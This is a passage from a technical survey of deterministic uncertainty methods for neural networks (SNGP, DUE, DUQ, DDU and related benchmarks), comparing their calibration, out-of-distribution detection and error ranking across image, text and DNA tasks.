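For images, Liu and colleagues trained the same four versions of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten training runs each. The table shows calibration error (ECE) on familiar images and AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones, with confidence as the detection score. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and vice versa.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE | House numbers | Other CIFAR | CIFAR-100: ECE | House numbers | Other CIFAR |
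|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.027 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.111 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| GP layer only | 0.017 | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.034 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.030 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.041 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.009 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.028 | 0.838 | 0.819 |

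SNGP improved on the ordinary network in every column, with almost the same accuracy (95.7% against 95.8% on CIFAR-10, and 80.3% against 80.4% on CIFAR-100). Calibration improved a lot on CIFAR-100, and calibration error was also lower on corrupted images. Detection of house numbers improved clearly, but the network trained on CIFAR-100 hardly improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images, which look much more like its training images than house numbers do.

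Nearly all of these gains came from the GP layer. Adding spectral normalization changed the AUROC on house numbers from 0.964 to 0.960 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.846 for CIFAR-100. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

The DUE experiment left open how much the constraint itself contributes. In this comparison, all four versions use the same network, and the constraint contributed almost nothing. Liu and colleagues used random features where DUE uses inducing points, so the result may not carry over exactly to DUE, but it suggests that a GP on a Wide ResNet can detect house numbers well without spectral normalization.

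Liu and colleagues also combined the GP layer with the gradient penalty from DUQ. On house numbers, the combination scored 0.939 for CIFAR-10 and 0.777 for CIFAR-100, worse than the GP layer alone and slightly worse than the ordinary network.

The ImageNet experiments measured calibration but not detection. SNGP reduced the calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 0.032 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 76.2% to 76.1%. Adding only the GP layer reduced the error to 0.017, and adding only spectral normalization raised it to 0.079.

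The choice of score made a considerable difference. Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it ignores whether they are all near zero. The Dempster–Shafer score uses this information:

u(x) = K / (K + exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

Two logits of 0 give a score of 0.5, and two logits of 5 give 0.007, although the confidence is 0.5 in both cases. A GP produces the first pattern far from the data, while the second could come from an ambiguous but familiar image. With this score, the CIFAR-10 model reached an AUROC of 0.984 on house numbers.

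The Mahalanobis distance, applied to SNGP's features, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 0.742, while the other scores reached about 0.90. Liu and colleagues suspect that models with a GP layer preserve background features, which distort the distance. If they are right, keeping more information in the features can make detection worse when the score treats all of it alike.

### Results on text and DNA

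The language test used CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. It has 150 sentences for each of 150 services, plus requests that belong to none of them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the 150 services and checked whether they could use its confidence to identify the other requests.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 |
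| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| GP layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 |

Here the two changes worked better together than either did alone, and SNGP detected the unfamiliar requests about as well as the ensemble.

However, the researchers applied spectral normalization to only one layer of BERT, the dense layer that processes the sentence summary just before the output. They left the transformer layers unconstrained because they judged that pretraining already preserved distances well enough and that further constraints might do harm. So the improvement cannot come from constraining the whole feature extractor.

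A third test used short stretches of bacterial DNA. The network learned to recognise ten kinds of bacteria, and the unfamiliar data came from 60 kinds that scientists discovered later. The AUROC was 0.640 for an ordinary network, 0.658 with spectral normalization, 0.654 with the GP layer and 0.672 with both (SNGP). Even SNGP was not much better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

Spectral normalization alone also raised accuracy on the familiar bacteria from 84.4% to 85.6%. This suggests that part of its benefit came from reducing overfitting, as ordinary regularization does. The DNA network had one convolutional layer and one dense layer before its output, with no residual blocks, so the theory about preserving distances did not apply to it.

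### How much residual blocks can shrink distances

That theory is a bound on how far a chain of residual blocks can move two inputs together or apart. Suppose the function g in a block has Lipschitz constant a, meaning that |g(x) − g(x')| is never more than a times |x − x'|. After the block, the difference between the two inputs is

(x − x') + (g(x) − g(x'))

The second part can cancel at most a fraction a of the first, so at least (1 − a)|x − x'| remains. It can also add at most that fraction, which gives an upper limit of (1 + a)|x − x'|. After n blocks, the limits are

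(1 − a)ⁿ |x − x'| ≤ |h(x) − h(x')| ≤ (1 + a)ⁿ |x − x'|

This is Proposition 3 of Liu and colleagues. The table shows the two factors for ten blocks.

| Lipschitz constant a | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

Even a = 0.5 gives a very weak guarantee. An input 100 units from a training point could end up with features only 0.1 units away. A GP with an RBF kernel of length scale 1 and that single noise-free training point would then have a variance of about 0.01 at the input, as if the input were close to the training data. These are worst cases, and a trained network may shrink distances much less.

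If a is 1 or more, there is no guarantee, because a block could cancel its input completely. The proposition as stated allows a = 1, but the lower factor is then zero, which does not meet the definition of a distance-preserving map.

The caps in the image experiments were far above 1. Liu and colleagues used 6 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 10 for the DNA network. DUE used 3, and the 2026 benchmark in *probly* uses 6 for SNGP. Only the BERT experiment used a cap below 1 (0.95), and it applied to a single layer without a residual connection.

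The cap also applies to each weight matrix, not to the whole block. A block of a Wide ResNet contains two convolutions, so with a cap of 6 on each, g could stretch distances by a factor of up to 36, before counting batch normalization.

Liu and colleagues recommend trying caps of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and so on, and choosing the smallest one that keeps the original accuracy. They found that convolutional layers need larger caps, which they attribute to the method's imprecise estimate of a convolution's largest singular value, and to batch normalization and dropout, which rescale the layers further. So a cap of 6 does not mean the true Lipschitz constant is 6. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that the usual estimate for larger convolutions is a lower bound on the true value, so a layer can exceed its cap.

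Proposition 3 also assumes that the inputs and the features have the same number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the Wide ResNet reduces them to 640. No continuous function can do this for all possible images without mapping some different images to the same features. The network could still keep natural photographs apart if, as Liu and colleagues consider likely, they occupy a much smaller part of the input space. But unfamiliar inputs may lie outside that part.

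The bound therefore guarantees nothing for any network in the published SNGP experiments. It gives a reason to try spectral normalization with residual connections, but evidence that the combination works has to come from the experiments.

### Which distance the network preserves

The definition of distance awareness assumes a metric that reflects meaningful differences between inputs. Spectral normalization limits changes in Euclidean distance, which for photographs is the pixel-by-pixel distance that deep kernels were meant to avoid. Text has a similar problem, since adding the single word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

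In 2020, Liu and colleagues argued that combining an upper and a lower limit usually gives features a meaningful geometry. The upper limit makes the network less sensitive to meaningless noise, and the lower limit keeps it sensitive to meaningful changes. But both limits apply equally in every input direction, so the lower limit also forces the network to preserve some meaningless changes, and the upper limit also restricts its response to small but important ones.

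The 2022 paper gives a more formal reply in Proposition 5, under which features that preserve Euclidean distance also preserve the meaningful distance, with looser constants. Suppose two sentences are 1 unit apart in Euclidean distance but 10 units apart in meaning, and the features preserve at least half of the Euclidean distance. The sentences' features could then be only 0.5 units apart, which is 5% of their distance in meaning.

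However, these constants depend on the pair of inputs. For almost any two inputs with different features, some constants will fit. A useful guarantee would need the same constants for all pairs, which would require a limit on how much the two distances can differ. Nobody has established such a limit for photographs or text.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that spectral normalization gives only a loose guarantee, and they suggest pretraining and data augmentation as ways to teach a network which differences matter. AugMix, for example, trains the network on distorted versions of each image with the same label. It raised the GP layer's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.964 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.855 for CIFAR-100. Adding spectral normalization raised the CIFAR-100 score further, to 0.870, but did not improve the CIFAR-10 score, which was 0.976.

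### Variance that shrinks where there are no data

Another objection concerns the random features. An exact GP has a separate value at every input, and observations in one region provide almost no information about a distant one. SNGP's output layer has only D weights for each class, and every training point provides information about all of them. With enough data, little uncertainty about the weights remains, so the variance falls everywhere, including where there is no training data.

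van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-dimensional regression problem whose training data left a gap between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high. With 1,000,000 points from the same distribution, it was as low in the gap as in regions full of data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both datasets, because its inducing points keep the original kernel.

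A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the training points' random feature vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over all D directions. Each direction then has a precision of 1 + n/D, where n is the number of training points, so the variance at any input is

1 / (1 + n/D)

For D = 1,024, the variance is 0.51 with 1,000 points and 0.001 with 1,000,000. Real features are not spread so evenly, so the variance would fall more slowly in some directions.

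The effect is probably weaker in classification. The factor p(1 − p) in the precision matrix gives little weight to training inputs that the network classifies confidently. If p is 0.999 for every image, 50,000 training images count only as much as 50 points would in the regression formula.

For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues also replaced the sum over the training set with a moving average over batches. By their formula, this average settles at about the contribution of one batch, so it does not grow with the size of the dataset. The resulting variance is therefore no longer the one that the Laplace approximation would give for the full training set.

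Their own one-dimensional test is more favourable to random features. SNGP's output layer closely followed an exact GP, apart from ripples caused by the cosines, while a GP with inducing points did not return to a mean of zero away from the data. They add that a newer version of the inducing-point method may fix this. The test did not vary the number of training points, so it does not resolve the objection.

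It is unclear how much the type of GP matters for images. In the comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUE separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958, and SNGP scored 0.940. But Liu and colleagues reported 0.960 for SNGP on the same task. The gap between the two SNGP results is larger than the gap between DUE and SNGP in the first comparison, so details of training and scoring may matter as much as the type of GP.

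### Preserving distances without losing accuracy

Liu and colleagues say that strictly preserving distances is impossible and probably undesirable. If ten residual blocks must preserve at least half of every distance, each block can have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.067. The blocks would then change their inputs very little, and the network could learn only simple functions.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process aims to preserve distances approximately. Unconstrained training tends to stretch the features enormously along the few directions that separate the classes and to flatten the rest. A loose cap limits the stretching, so some differences along the other directions may survive. This is reasonable, but it gives up the guarantee that distances are preserved, and the image results do not show a clear benefit from the cap.

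Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 theoretical analysis in which Smith and colleagues concluded that, under mild assumptions, residual networks with spectral normalization approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of their inputs. The low frequencies of an image are its broad areas of light and colour, not its fine texture and sharp edges. This could explain how a network that repeatedly reduces an image's resolution can still keep many images apart. Preserving these distances would not help the network detect unfamiliar images that differ from the training data only in fine detail.

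### Spline networks and knots that do not exist

Ataei and colleagues point out another way for a distance-awareness guarantee to fail, which is that SNGP's distance awareness refers to distances in the learned feature space. Their method, DAREK, measures distance between inputs directly. It applies to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection is a learned spline, a curve of a single variable made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. DAREK places the knots at selected training inputs and computes an error limit for each curve that is zero at the knots and larger between them.

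With several input coordinates, the first layer adds up the limits for the separate coordinates. Suppose the selected training inputs are (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The first coordinate then has knots at −1 and 1, and the second at 0 and 2. The total is zero at both training inputs, but also at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. Ataei and colleagues call these extra points fictitious knots. With m selected inputs and n coordinates, the grid of knots can have mⁿ points, only m of which are selected inputs. For example, five inputs with two coordinates can produce 25 grid points, 20 of them fictitious.

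Their repair, called drainage, adds a minimum uncertainty that rises linearly with distance to the nearest real knot. Outside a small box around each real knot, the method uses the larger of this minimum and the original limit. They prove that, if the slope is steep enough, uncertainty never falls as an input moves directly away from its nearest real knot.

To measure the effect, they drew random test points and counted how often uncertainty increased away from the nearest knot. On a problem with two coordinates, the share rose from 84% to 99.5% for a one-layer network, compared with 100% for a GP. On a task of locating faces in photographs reduced to 100 coordinates, it rose from 96.3% to 99.9%. Ensembles scored about 50% on both.

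The repaired method scores well partly because it inserts the distance directly into the uncertainty. The measure checks only the direction in which uncertainty changes, not whether its size is appropriate, and it can hide the original problem. The unrepaired method scored higher with 100 coordinates than with two, even though the number of fictitious knots grows enormously with the number of coordinates. Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that random test points can understate a failure concentrated near the fictitious knots.

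A fictitious knot somewhat resembles the sparrow in front of the lake. Each of its coordinates appears in some training input, but no training input combines them all. An uncertainty estimate computed by checking each coordinate separately and adding the results will therefore be zero at the knot, regardless of the number of training points.

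## Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and tests on corrupted images

SNGP and DUQ both replace a classifier's output layer, which makes training more complicated. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), asked whether replacing the layer is necessary once the features are well arranged. Their method keeps the ordinary softmax layer and, after training, measures how densely the training data's features are packed around an input's features. In their tests, DDU detected unfamiliar datasets better than SNGP or DUQ. But when other researchers used the same density to predict a classifier's mistakes, it did much worse than the softmax output it was meant to improve on.

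### One Gaussian per class

DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalization and the usual cross-entropy loss. Mukhoti and colleagues also made two small changes to the network so it loses less information. Where the network halves the image resolution, the residual connection averages each block of four pixels instead of keeping only the top-left one. The activation function multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

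After training, one pass through the training set collects the feature vectors z = h(x). For each class c, the method computes their mean μ_c, their covariance matrix Σ_c and the class's share π_c of the training data. The density at a new feature vector is

q(z) = sum over classes c of π_c × N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the Gaussian density. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, the method uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities,

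H = − sum over classes k of p_k log p_k

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have the same.

Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature z, with mean −2 in one class, mean 2 in the other, and variance 1 in both. A softmax layer that fits these classes perfectly has a logit gap of 4z.

| Feature z | Density | Confidence | Entropy | Interpretation |
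|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.50 | 0.69 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | Familiar and clear |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | above 0.9999 | 0.00 | Unfamiliar |

Entropy alone cannot separate the last two rows. Density separates them easily, but it barely indicates that both labels are equally likely at z = 0.

DDU first rejects any input whose density falls below a threshold, which can be set using only the training data. For the remaining inputs, the user relies on the softmax probabilities. Temperature scaling can improve those probabilities without affecting the density.

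The Mahalanobis detector is similar to Deep Deterministic Uncertainty but uses one covariance matrix for all classes. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, its original version needed altered inputs, features from several layers and some unfamiliar data for tuning. They suspect it needed these because nothing protected its features from collapse.

### Why the two uncertainties need separate models

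The Gaussians could also classify inputs, by comparing the terms of the sum. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because a density model should maximise log q(z), while a classifier should maximise log p(y | z), and a mixture with one Gaussian per class usually can't do both. In a synthetic example with 4% wrong labels, the mixture gave no aleatoric uncertainty to an ambiguous point.

DUQ has a similar difficulty because it gives each input only one uncertainty score. An ambiguous input lies between two centroids, at some distance from both, so it can get the same score as an unfamiliar input.

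Softmax entropy also cannot replace feature density for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two separately trained networks are given an unfamiliar input, and one assigns a probability of 0.99 to class A while the other assigns 0.99 to class B. Each network's entropy is 0.06, but their average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69. On an ambiguous familiar input, both networks predict an even split, so each network's entropy and the entropy of their average are all 0.69. Ranking the inputs by either network's entropy alone would therefore make the unfamiliar input appear less uncertain than the ambiguous one.

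Mukhoti and colleagues generalise this in Proposition 5.2. The entropy of an averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the networks plus a term for their disagreement. If the averaged prediction has the same entropy on two inputs but the networks disagree more on one of them, at least one network must have lower entropy on that input than on the other. Someone who trains a single network can't know in advance whether it will be such a network.

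### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

This problem is hard to see on standard image datasets because they contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which has 120,000 training images. Half the images are ordinary handwritten digits, and the other half could plausibly be more than one digit. They made each ambiguous image by mixing a generative network's internal codes for two digits and decoding the result. They filtered out junk images using the disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers, then drew labels for the rest at random from the ensemble's predicted probabilities.

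They trained three networks on it and used pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) as unfamiliar data.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization (DDU) | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Softmax entropy did about equally well for all three, because it was high for many ambiguous digits and varied widely for the clothes. The density of the DDU network separated digits from clothes almost perfectly. When the researchers trained that network on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST, the density at the test digits rose while the entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected result, since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

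Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the other two networks' low scores to feature collapse, but the evidence is indirect. Two quite different feature vectors can have the same density, so overlapping densities don't prove that the networks mapped any images of clothes to the same features as digits. LeNet and VGG-16 also lack residual connections and differ from ResNet-18 in other ways, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

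### House numbers and other photographs

The main test used a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over 25 training runs, for three unfamiliar datasets, including Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 96.0% |
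| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| DDU without spectral normalization | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 96.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 96.6% |

DDU matched the ensemble with one network instead of five. Its lead over SNGP is less certain, because Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by the entropy of its averaged predictions. Liu and colleagues had used the Dempster–Shafer score and obtained 98.4% for SNGP on house numbers, which would put SNGP ahead of DDU.

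The fourth row helps show how much the constraint on the features contributes, which the DUE and SNGP experiments left open. On house numbers, replacing entropy with density raised the AUROC by 1.7 percentage points, and adding spectral normalization raised it by another 1.8. On the other two datasets, the constraint added less than half a point.

Results were more mixed for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Spectral normalization made no difference to the density's AUROC on house numbers (87.5% either way), but raised it from 78.1% to 83.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Without the constraint, the density did worse on Tiny ImageNet than the same network's softmax entropy, which scored 81.5%. The Tiny ImageNet result is probably the best evidence in these experiments that the constraint can matter, though it comes from one pair of datasets.

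No method worked well on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy detected images from ImageNet-O, a set of images outside the ImageNet classes, with an AUROC of 50.7%. DDU reached 59.4%, and an ensemble of three, scored by the disagreement between its members, reached 55.5%.

### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is a practical use of the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. A program starts with a few labelled images and repeatedly selects others for a person to label. Labelling an ambiguous image does little to improve the program's predictions, so the program should select images with high epistemic uncertainty.

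On ordinary MNIST digits, a network that used softmax entropy to choose which images to label needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy. DDU needed 160, and an ensemble of three networks that chose by disagreement needed 155. Mukhoti and colleagues then made the task harder with a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the softmax network's accuracy peaked at about 50%.

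That pool was deliberately extreme. The benchmark published with *probly* tested active learning on two ordinary tabular datasets and found that total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty alone. The paper suggests that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. The advantage of using epistemic uncertainty alone may therefore depend on how many inherently ambiguous items the pool contains.

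### A measure for ranking errors

A deployed classifier will receive many images that belong to its classes but are blurred, noisy or badly lit. Rejecting them all would be wasteful, because the classifier may still get most of them right. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested whether single-network uncertainty methods assign higher uncertainty to wrong predictions than to correct ones as images get gradually worse.

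They call this property calibration, but it differs from the agreement between confidence and accuracy that ECE measures. DDU's density is not a probability, so it has no ECE. The researchers looked only at how the predictions rank by uncertainty.

Their measure is the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). Sort N predictions from least to most uncertain, and let F(i) be the accuracy among the first i. Random sorting would give the overall accuracy A at every point, on average. The area is

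AULC = (1/N) × (sum over i of F(i) / A) − 1

and rAULC divides this by the area that a perfect ordering would have, with all correct predictions first. A perfect ordering therefore scores 1, random ordering scores about 0, and a negative score means that the more certain predictions tend to be the wrong ones.

With four predictions, two right and two wrong, A = 0.5. A perfect ordering (right, right, wrong, wrong) has accuracies of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and an area of 0.58. The ordering (right, wrong, right, wrong) has accuracies of 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, and an area of 0.33, so its rAULC is 0.33 / 0.58 = 0.57. Reversing that ordering gives an rAULC of −0.57.

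Dividing by the perfect area makes comparisons between classifiers of different accuracy fairer. The measure also gives extra weight to the most certain predictions, because they count in every later F(i), so a mistake on one of them lowers the score a lot.

### Results on degraded images

For photographs, Postels and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-100-C. These datasets apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, to the usual test images at five levels of severity. They computed the rAULC for each kind of corruption, pooling the clean images with all five levels, and averaged the results over the 15 kinds.

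They also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of a street scene. One test used corrupted photographs of real streets. The other used a driving simulator. The network trained on midday scenes, and the researchers then lowered the sun in small steps to below the horizon and added increasingly heavy rain.

The table gives the rAULC. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of one network at test time and averages several passes.

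| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Street photographs | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| DUQ | 0.61 | did not converge | did not converge | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| DDU | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

DDU's density was far worse than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network in every column. On simulated driving it was slightly worse than random ordering. Two other methods that fit Gaussians to the features also scored below softmax entropy on both CIFAR datasets, though by less than DDU.

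Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-network method that consistently beats softmax entropy. Their results on simulated driving, which they considered the more realistic kind of shift, don't support this. Softmax entropy scored 0.818 there and SNGP scored 0.813. The difference is tiny, but no method in their table beat softmax entropy on this shift.

DDU's segmentation result also depends on how they adapted the method. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features at each position in a coarse grid, then interpolated the densities to get a value for every pixel. Mukhoti and colleagues had designed and tested DDU for whole images, so the adaptation might partly explain a failure on segmentation, though not the results in the two CIFAR columns.

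### Stronger regularization, no clear gain

If feature collapse were the main obstacle, a stronger constraint on the features should give better uncertainty. Postels and colleagues checked this with small networks trained on MNIST and tested on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For each method, they varied the regularization strength and computed its correlation with the rAULC.

| Method | Constraint | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
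|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input | 0.76 | 0.96 |

For DUQ, stronger regularization correlated with worse ranking of errors. DDU and SNGP use the same constraint, yet their correlations have opposite signs, which suggests that the constraint has no dependable effect. Only MIR showed a clear positive relationship. It trains the network so that a second network can reconstruct the input from the features. The researchers suspect that MIR differs because it does not use distances between inputs, since Euclidean distance between images means little.

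Rotated digits are an awkward test, though. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so no uncertainty estimate should be expected to catch the error when a network confidently calls it a 9. The constraint also wasn't invented to rank errors reliably, but Postels and colleagues report that its strength did not correlate well with detection of unfamiliar data either.

### Detecting a foreign dataset and predicting errors

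The good results of Mukhoti and colleagues and the bad ones of Postels and colleagues can both be right, because the two groups tested the density on different tasks. Mukhoti and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C, where DDU did better than SNGP and softmax entropy, but they measured how well the density separated corrupted images from clean ones, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

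A score can detect corrupted images perfectly but detect classification errors poorly, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 clean images right and 90 of 100 mildly corrupted ones. A score that ranks every corrupted image as more unusual than every clean one, but is random within each group, has an AUROC of 100% for detecting corruption and only 59% for detecting errors. A score that ranks all 15 errors above all correct predictions, but is otherwise random, has an AUROC of 100% for detecting errors and only 52.5% for detecting corruption.

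The earlier example with a single feature shows why density in particular can rank errors badly. At z = 5 the density is 0.002, about 24 times lower than at z = 0, but the prediction is almost certainly correct because the point lies far out on the side of one class. The prediction at z = 0 is wrong half the time. Density falls in every direction away from the training data, but moving an input's features causes an error only if they cross a boundary between classes. A foggy photograph of a truck may have unusual features that still place it clearly in the truck class.

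Postels and colleagues give a similar explanation. They accept that the position of a feature vector contains some information about whether the prediction is correct, but say it also contains much that is irrelevant. Another reason they give, in an appendix, is that these methods treat the network's weights as fixed and so ignore one source of uncertainty. This can't be the main reason, because softmax entropy also comes from a network with fixed weights and did much better.

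The difference between the tasks does not explain everything. The DDU model of Postels and colleagues was also bad at detecting unfamiliar datasets. Its AUROC on house numbers was 66.3%, compared with 92.5% for their SNGP and 93.7% for their ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues obtained 94.8% for DDU with the same type of network, a ResNet-50. The two groups trained their networks differently (accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4% for Postels and colleagues and 94.9% for Mukhoti and colleagues), and DDU seems to be sensitive to this. A better-trained DDU might have ranked errors somewhat better too.

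Postels and colleagues also tested only half of the method, the density. Mukhoti and colleagues meant the density to reject unfamiliar inputs and the softmax entropy to warn of doubtful predictions among the rest. DDU's softmax layer is ordinary, so a user who wants to rank errors can use its entropy and should get about the same result as with any other softmax network. Relying on the density alone for this purpose is a mistake, and the experiments show how poorly it works.

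### Benchmarks on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and compared 18 of them on ImageNet, leaving out DUQ because it was unstable and needed too much memory. One task was to tell mildly corrupted images from clean ones. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 67.5%, although it had done well on this kind of task with CIFAR-10-C.

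The Mahalanobis detector ranked first, but it had an unfair advantage because it was tuned on the same corruptions, at the same severity, as the test. Mucsányi and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared one severity level higher. The detector was useless for ranking errors on familiar images, and its scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image. Most methods scored within 1.4 percentage points of an ordinary network on ranking errors.

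Mucsányi and colleagues see the detector's narrowness as a strength. Many methods derive an epistemic and an aleatoric estimate from the same set of predictions, and on ImageNet the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, which made them nearly redundant. The Mahalanobis score and the output of an ordinary network had a rank correlation of only 0.15. This supports DDU's use of separate scores for the two kinds of uncertainty, even though DDU's own density did badly.

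The 2026 benchmark in *probly* is the most recent broad comparison. It divides unfamiliar datasets into near ones, which resemble the training images, and far ones, such as photographs of textures for a model trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
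| DUQ | 85.7% | 90.2% | not tested | not tested |
| SNGP | 84.7% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| DDU | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DDU again did about as well as an ensemble. On ImageNet, it was slightly better than an ordinary network for far datasets but almost ten points worse for near ones. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, an unfamiliar animal's features can easily fall in a region that some class already occupies.

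DUQ and SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in every column, which contradicts the original papers. The benchmark mostly used settings from those papers instead of tuning each method. On ImageNet, it also started from a network pretrained without any constraint and trained it for only 20 more epochs, which may be too few for methods that reshape the features. Still, many users would apply the methods this way.

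The benchmark also measured each method's accuracy when it could abstain on the inputs with the highest uncertainty. DDU scored 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and 0.928 on ImageNet (1 is perfect), slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.993 and 0.927. This does not contradict Postels and colleagues, because DDU's abstentions here were based on its softmax entropy.

### Adding a distance to confidence

A natural compromise is to combine confidence with a distance in feature space. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, rescaling each feature coordinate and then measuring the distance from an input's features to the average features of its predicted class. A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 images used this distance, confidence and entropy to predict errors.

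| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 92.3% | 8 |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 |
| Confidence and entropy | 92.4% | 8 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 88.1% | 34 |

Adding the distance made the ranking worse, and the damage was greatest among the predictions that the score trusted most.

When 1,000 labelled images were used to set a threshold that guaranteed at most 5% errors among accepted predictions, the classifier could answer on 84.8% of the test images using entropy, 80.6% using all three scores combined, and 62.0% using distance alone. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on distance or the combined score met the target with the required certainty, so the classifier would have had to decline every image.

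The regression could in principle have ignored the distance by giving it no weight, but it was fitted to only 76 errors and maximised the likelihood of the labels instead of the quality of the ranking. Gogulapati suspects that most confident predictions have almost the same confidence, so even a small weight on a noisy distance reorders them. The study shows that one obvious way of combining the scores fails, but not that distance contains no new information. It also covers only one training run on clean images, with a simpler distance than DDU's density. Distance might be more useful for corrupted or unfamiliar images.

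### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied corruption that is common in satellite images. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each of 16 image encoders, keeping the encoders' weights fixed. Some encoders had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. They then added simulated cloud and other degradation to the test images.

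Every encoder performed worse as corruption increased, and the classifiers became overconfident. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but confidence stayed so high that a rule for rejecting uncertain inputs rejected almost none. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles fixed this.
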